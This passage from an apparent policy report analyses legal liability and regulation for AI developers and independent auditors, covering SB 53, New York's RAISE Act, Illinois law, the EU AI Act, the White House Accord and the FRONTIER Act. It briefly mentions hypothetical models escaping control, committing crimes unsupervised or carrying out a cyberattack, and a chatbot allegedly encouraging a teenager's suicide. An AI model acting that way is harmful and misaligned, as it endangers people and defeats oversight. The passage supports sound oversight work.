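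| The maker is bankrupt and the auditor has only $500,000 | Auditor $500,000, publisher $500,000; the hospital recovers everything | Auditor $300,000, publisher $100,000; the hospital loses $600,000 |

Joint liability protects the hospital, but in the last row the publisher pays half the loss although it bears only a tenth of the blame. Small evaluators might therefore refuse to work for makers that could go bankrupt, including start-ups whose products nobody else has tested. Proportionate liability protects evaluators, but the people who relied on them bear the risk that the maker can't pay. England generally uses joint liability, Australia has proportionate liability for many financial losses, and American states differ. In the Bathurst case, the trial judge held Standard & Poor's, ABN Amro and the firm that sold the notes to the councils equally responsible, but the appeal court held that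 the law didn't allow dividing liability this way for every type of claim.

The hospital's own carelessness can reduce the total. If a court found it 20% at fault for ignoring complaints from its doctors, the others would owe $800,000 between them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a driver who would probably receive reduced damages after following an AI-planned route that they knew was hazardous.

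Sometimes no single mistake was decisive. Suppose a committee requires two favourable reports before buying a chatbot and gets three, all careless. Each author can say the committee would have bought it without their report. The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's mistake, and on that test all three might escape liability. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why English courts couldn't use a different test for AI harms, which is whether each defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. The Supreme Court has recently endorsed that test as a general principle, but courts have mostly applied it to industrial disease and medical negligence, so it might not help a committee whose only loss was financial.

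Hospitals may also have to pay when they did nothing wrong. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, explain that an NHS trust owes its patients a duty it can't hand over to a supplier. If a diagnostic tool it bought harms a patient, the trust must compensate the patient and can then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. To get a contribution from the tool's auditor, the trust would have to show that the auditor was also liable to the patient. Otherwise it would need its own claim against the auditor, based on its reliance on the audit report.

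### How liability can discourage testing

The threat of paying damages should make people check more carefully before they vouch for a system. But Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it can also make AI developers less willing to look for risks. A company that tests its product and finds a danger has created evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew. This evidence makes the company easier to sue and exposes it to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when the conduct was especially bad. Regulators in other industries push companies to test anyway, but he thinks AI developers face no comparable pressure.

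Suppose the chatbot's maker suspects that the true rate is nearer 6% than 1%. If it reads 2,000 conversations and confirms this, it has to fix the problem or risk a jury seeing the results. If it reads none, an injured patient has to prove that the maker should have looked.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company can also cite its testing as proof that it was careful. In a recent case, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI rushed out the model he used, compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. Developers therefore have a reason to do some testing, but they may do only enough to have something to show a court, while avoiding the tests most likely to find a problem.

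Liability without fault would not solve this, in Ramakrishnan's view, because evidence of a developer's bad conduct would still lead to larger awards. It could even make things worse by giving developers a reason to release models for anyone to download, which is riskier. There would be no company logs, so victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attacker had used, and the developer would be less likely to have to pay. Under negligence law, the developer would have to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury would call the release itself careless.

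The UK taskforce raises a similar worry in its statement. It thinks developers who release updates to fix dangers may be more likely to have taken on a duty to users, which seems to penalise them for helping. A&O Shearman replies that a developer that stops fixing problems makes injuries more likely and could breach any duty a court still finds it owes. This is a fair answer for dangers the developer already knows of, but it gives developers less reason to look for new ones.

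Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make developers pay extra damages if they harm someone without having investigated and disclosed the harm, or without having hired competent independent evaluators. He also points out that evaluators depend on developers for access, often used to work for them, and may still own shares in them. Injured people may therefore struggle to find experts to testify for them. He wants courts to let juries decide cases without expert evidence of the developer's specific mistake when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging someone to kill himself.

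Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether auditors and credit raters will be careful without the threat of lawsuits. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) gives the usual argument that they will, which is that an auditor with many clients has too much reputation to lose by covering for one of them. She also reports the standard objections that outsiders often can't tell when an auditor has failed, and that one client can matter more to an auditor than its reputation with everybody else. Both problems are serious in AI, where few outsiders can repeat an evaluation and a handful of developers control access to the most capable models.

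Some scholars would therefore hold financial gatekeepers liable even when they weren't careless. Langenbucher argues that this rule would be wrong for people who check AI systems, and prefers accreditation and rules on independence. Ramakrishnan similarly defends negligence law as the best basis for compensating people when developers are at fault, but he thinks developers should also have a legal duty to investigate the dangers of their systems, and that independent parties should have the power to confirm that they have done so before anyone is hurt.

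## Laws, regulators and oversight of auditors

California already imposes part of the duty to investigate that Ramakrishnan wants, but only on companies that train the largest AI models. Similar rules take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and bills are pending in Congress. These rules mostly govern what developers say and do. Few cover auditors, and none covers rating organisations, journalists or health publishers, who are still subject to advertising and negligence law.

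| Rule | Who must obey it | Start date | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for models in New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
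| EU's AI Act | Providers of AI, and official assessors | In stages from February 2025 | For false information, 1% or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House Accord | Six US companies, voluntarily | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers and licensed verifiers | Not law | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model; $1 million for most other breaches |

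### What "reasonable" requires in California

California's *SB 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it. The law exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

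To qualify for that exemption, a developer's statement must be both made in good faith and reasonable. Good faith is honest belief, which Clifford's shipowner had. If honest belief were enough, the word "reasonable" would add nothing, so it must exclude some statements that the speaker sincerely believed. The obvious candidates are statements that nobody at the company had checked. Suppose a developer writes that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, because the previous model couldn't. If nobody tested the new model and it turns out to be far more helpful, the developer's sincerity won't be enough. It would have to show that it was sensible to assume the old result still held, given the cost of a test and the harm a mistake could cause.

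Under SB 53, a developer that ran no test would find it hard to argue that its statement was reasonable on the facts it had, because large developers must assess catastrophic risk under their own frameworks. A reassurance doesn't look reasonable if the company skipped an assessment it had promised to make. The *Omnicare* ruling on opinions given to investors supports the same conclusion. But no court appears to have interpreted the California wording yet, and the Act leaves open who has to prove that a statement was reasonable. Pao and colleagues advise companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it, which would help whoever has the burden of proof.

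Legislators added the exemption while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The exemption is still defensible. Without it, California could fine a developer that tested carefully but published a false figure because of an undetectable fault. Lackey saw nothing to blame in that case. Developers would then have a reason to publish less.

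The lower penalty is harder to defend. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and 0.002% for a company that earns $50 billion. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the fine. The Act also bans smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty for them.

Catastrophic risk is also defined narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, after a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime unsupervised or escapes control. A chatbot that harms patients one at a time doesn't meet this definition, so its maker's 1% figure remains a matter for the FTC.

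SB 53 also doesn't bind anyone who repeats a developer's claims. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law protects a developer's employees from retaliation if they report misleading safety statements to the authorities, but doesn't protect outside evaluators who do the same. So an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement would have no protection under SB 53 if it revealed that a developer's public account was false.

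### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's ban and exemption almost word for word. The amendment cut the penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the developers' reports, and large developers must cover its costs. California has no equivalent levy, so New York may have more staff to read companies' filings.

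People harmed by a model can't sue under the RAISE Act. The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, which could mean blaming an evaluator who had given the model a clean report.

Neither state requires an outside audit, but Illinois does under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's independence, experience and access to material (DLA Piper, 2026). Violations carry the same fines as in New York, and again only the Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

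The auditor measures each company against that company's own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). So a developer that promises little will pass easily. Still, such an audit could show whether a company keeps promises that outsiders can't check, such as those about who must approve a release.

### Fines and assessors in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) allows fines for giving officials false information. A company that answers a national authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if it shows that they acted intentionally or negligently. That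 is close to California's test, since a provider that took reasonable care isn't negligent. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, though, 3% is €1.5 billion.

The AI Act also directly regulates some assessors, called notified bodies, which national authorities approve to check whether products meet EU rules. They must be independent of the companies they assess, employ competent staff and normally carry liability insurance. An authority can suspend or withdraw a body's approval, and a body that neglects its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. These rules have applied since August 2025.

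For most uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. The medical chatbot may well need a notified body's assessment if its maker sells it for diagnosis. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

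For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it. Signatories promise to test such models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often. Signatories that use it must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

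### What the White House Accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026 six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed that each company would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date (CNA (2026)).

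National Law Review notes that the Accord leaves out a lot, including who counts as an independent auditor. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and after the December meeting they had four weeks left to find one. A company in that position will probably turn to an evaluator it already knows or to a large accounting firm with plenty of experience in auditing but little in AI.

The auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the Accord sets no method. One auditor could read the company's policies and interview its managers, another could spend a month trying to bypass a model's safeguards, and both could report that the controls appeared to work. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish the reports, so the public may see only the company's own account of the results.

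A false report has no consequences under the Accord itself, which President Trump called "morally binding". A company that publicly misdescribed its audit could still violate SB 53, which bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. It would do so, for example, by writing that an outside auditor had confirmed its safeguards against biological weapons when the auditor had looked only at cyberattacks. The ban doesn't cover the auditor, so anyone she misled would have to rely on the court-made liability for false reports.

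Supporters can fairly say that the Accord produced commitments within months and that a general duty to have working controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's institute, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). AVERI wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers. The Accord itself says it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

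### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, two months before the Accord, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four colleagues introduced a more detailed plan in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, as in Illinois. The biggest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company couldn't pass by promising little.

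Several of the bill's rules would have helped the evaluators who investigated OpenAI's agents. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same moment, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The report must describe any limits on what the verifier could examine. A senior official signs to certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to report it. The verifier may hire specialists for parts of the work but stays fully responsible for those parts, whereas American accounting rules let a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm.

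The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill's rule on false statements is also weaker than California's. It bars a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement in the reports that accompany new models, so a company that never tested its model could give a false reassurance without breaking the rule, because it wouldn't know the reassurance was false. The bill also includes California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, but a careless developer wouldn't need it. The rule is stricter for the biggest developers' reports to the government about how they are fixing problems. They could be fined for a material misrepresentation in those reports even if they didn't know it was false.

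The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on the same subjects, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. If the bill passed unchanged, the biggest developers would face much closer inspection, but the duty to check a public statement about catastrophic risk would largely disappear from this area of law. Obernolte favors a single standard because, he argues, a patchwork of state rules hampers companies (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Congress could keep the single standard and close the gap by deleting one word.

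OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. It too would override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither is close to passing. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

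### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Until then, American accountants had largely regulated themselves. PCAOB inspectors select finished audits and review the working papers, and the board can fine or bar auditors. An AI version could accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who skip necessary work.

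The main argument for inspection is that it changes what an auditor gains by skipping the work. Reading 2,000 chatbot conversations twice cost $60,000. Suppose an auditor cares only about money, and inspectors always spot skipped work when they reopen a file. If they reopen one audit in twenty, she will do the reading only if the penalty is above

$60,000 ÷ 0.05 = $1.2 million.

If inspectors reopen one in five audits, the same share of readings that engineers repeated in Gujarat, a $300,000 penalty is enough. An industry with six or seven leading developers produces so few audits that inspectors could reopen all of them, and a modest penalty would then be enough.

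Finding the inspectors would be harder. Most people who understand these evaluations work at the organisations that carry them out, so inspectors would often be judging former colleagues. The developer would also have to trust each of these additional outsiders with its secrets. While standards are unsettled, inspectors may only check that the paperwork is complete, a habit Haddon-Cave found in military safety audits. The PCAOB's record is mixed because its inspections caught failures without preventing them, and inspectors were still finding auditors who responded to signs of fraud only by asking more questions.

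For now, repeating some of the tests would probably do more good than reviewing files. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, without setting up a new body.

### Accreditation

Accreditation would settle who counts as an auditor, a question the Accord leaves open. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers and specialist endorsements, so a firm could qualify to assess cyberattack risks but not biological ones. A hospital could then look up whether the firm behind a report was qualified in the relevant subject.

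An accredited firm can still do a bad job. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it approved the maker of the industrial-silicone implants. That status showed that an authority had judged the firm competent, but patients had no way to know that nobody from the firm had tested an implant. Accreditation is worth much more if a firm can realistically lose it, so its value depends on inspecting firms.

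Licensing can also leave too few assessors. In 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines for medical devices, partly because notified bodies couldn't keep up with the work. Established firms may also write the entry requirements around their own methods, which would keep out newcomers with better ones. For these reasons, a licence should be required only for audits that the law mandates. A critic who puts fifty questions to a chatbot shouldn't need one to publish her results. Anthropic's plan for registration is lighter, because registrants normally have to tell the government who they are, while licensees have to prove they are fit for the job. Registration would bring in evaluators faster, but a hospital would learn less about them from it. Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether licensed verifiers would be feasible, according to DLA Piper.

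### Safe harbours, and the careless assessor

Legislators use "safe harbour" to mean protection from two different kinds of lawsuit. A developer might sue a researcher for testing its model in breach of its terms of use, or the victims of a disaster might sue an auditor who had wrongly reported that the model was safe.

There is a strong case for protecting researchers from developers, because a company can otherwise invoke its terms of use to stop people finding its mistakes. Signatories to the EU's code promise not to take legal action against independent evaluators who test in good faith and meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately accessing users' confidential data. A researcher who published a careless report would still be accountable to her readers.

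Protection from victims' lawsuits is much more contentious, and the FRONTIER Act would provide a great deal of it. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims for losses caused when a catastrophic risk materializes, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Suppose a verifier signs a report without examining the model, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property but injures nobody. The owners couldn't sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied deliberately.

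The argument for immunity is that a non-profit with $50 million can't pay for a $10 billion disaster and may not find an insurer willing to cover one. Without immunity, it would sensibly refuse the work, and the most dangerous models would have no verifier. But under the bill, a licensed verifier is immune however badly it did the assessment. Section 5 bans verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting anything, but its fines apply only to developers. Unless the Commerce Department's licensing rules added something stronger, a careless verifier would risk little more than losing its licence.

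Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practice, and they want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. This answers much of the objection, since an auditor who skipped the work would lose the protection. But AI auditing has few established practices. Until it has more, a court would have to decide what a competent auditor would have done, which is already the question in a negligence case. A checklist would be clearer, but an auditor could complete every item and ignore a red flag that wasn't on it. The conditions for protection should therefore include following up red flags and keeping notes an inspector can read.

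Legislators could also cap an auditor's liability. If the chatbot auditor has a one in twenty chance of being caught and sued, a cap of $1.2 million is enough to give her a financial reason to do the reading, by the same calculation as for inspections. She could probably insure against that much, but certainly not against $10 billion. The cap would have to rise with the cost of the work, because an auditor who can save $1 million by skipping a biological evaluation needs to face at least $20 million in damages at the same odds. Victims would recover only a small part of their loss from the auditor, so a cap is fair to them only if the developer remains liable for the rest.
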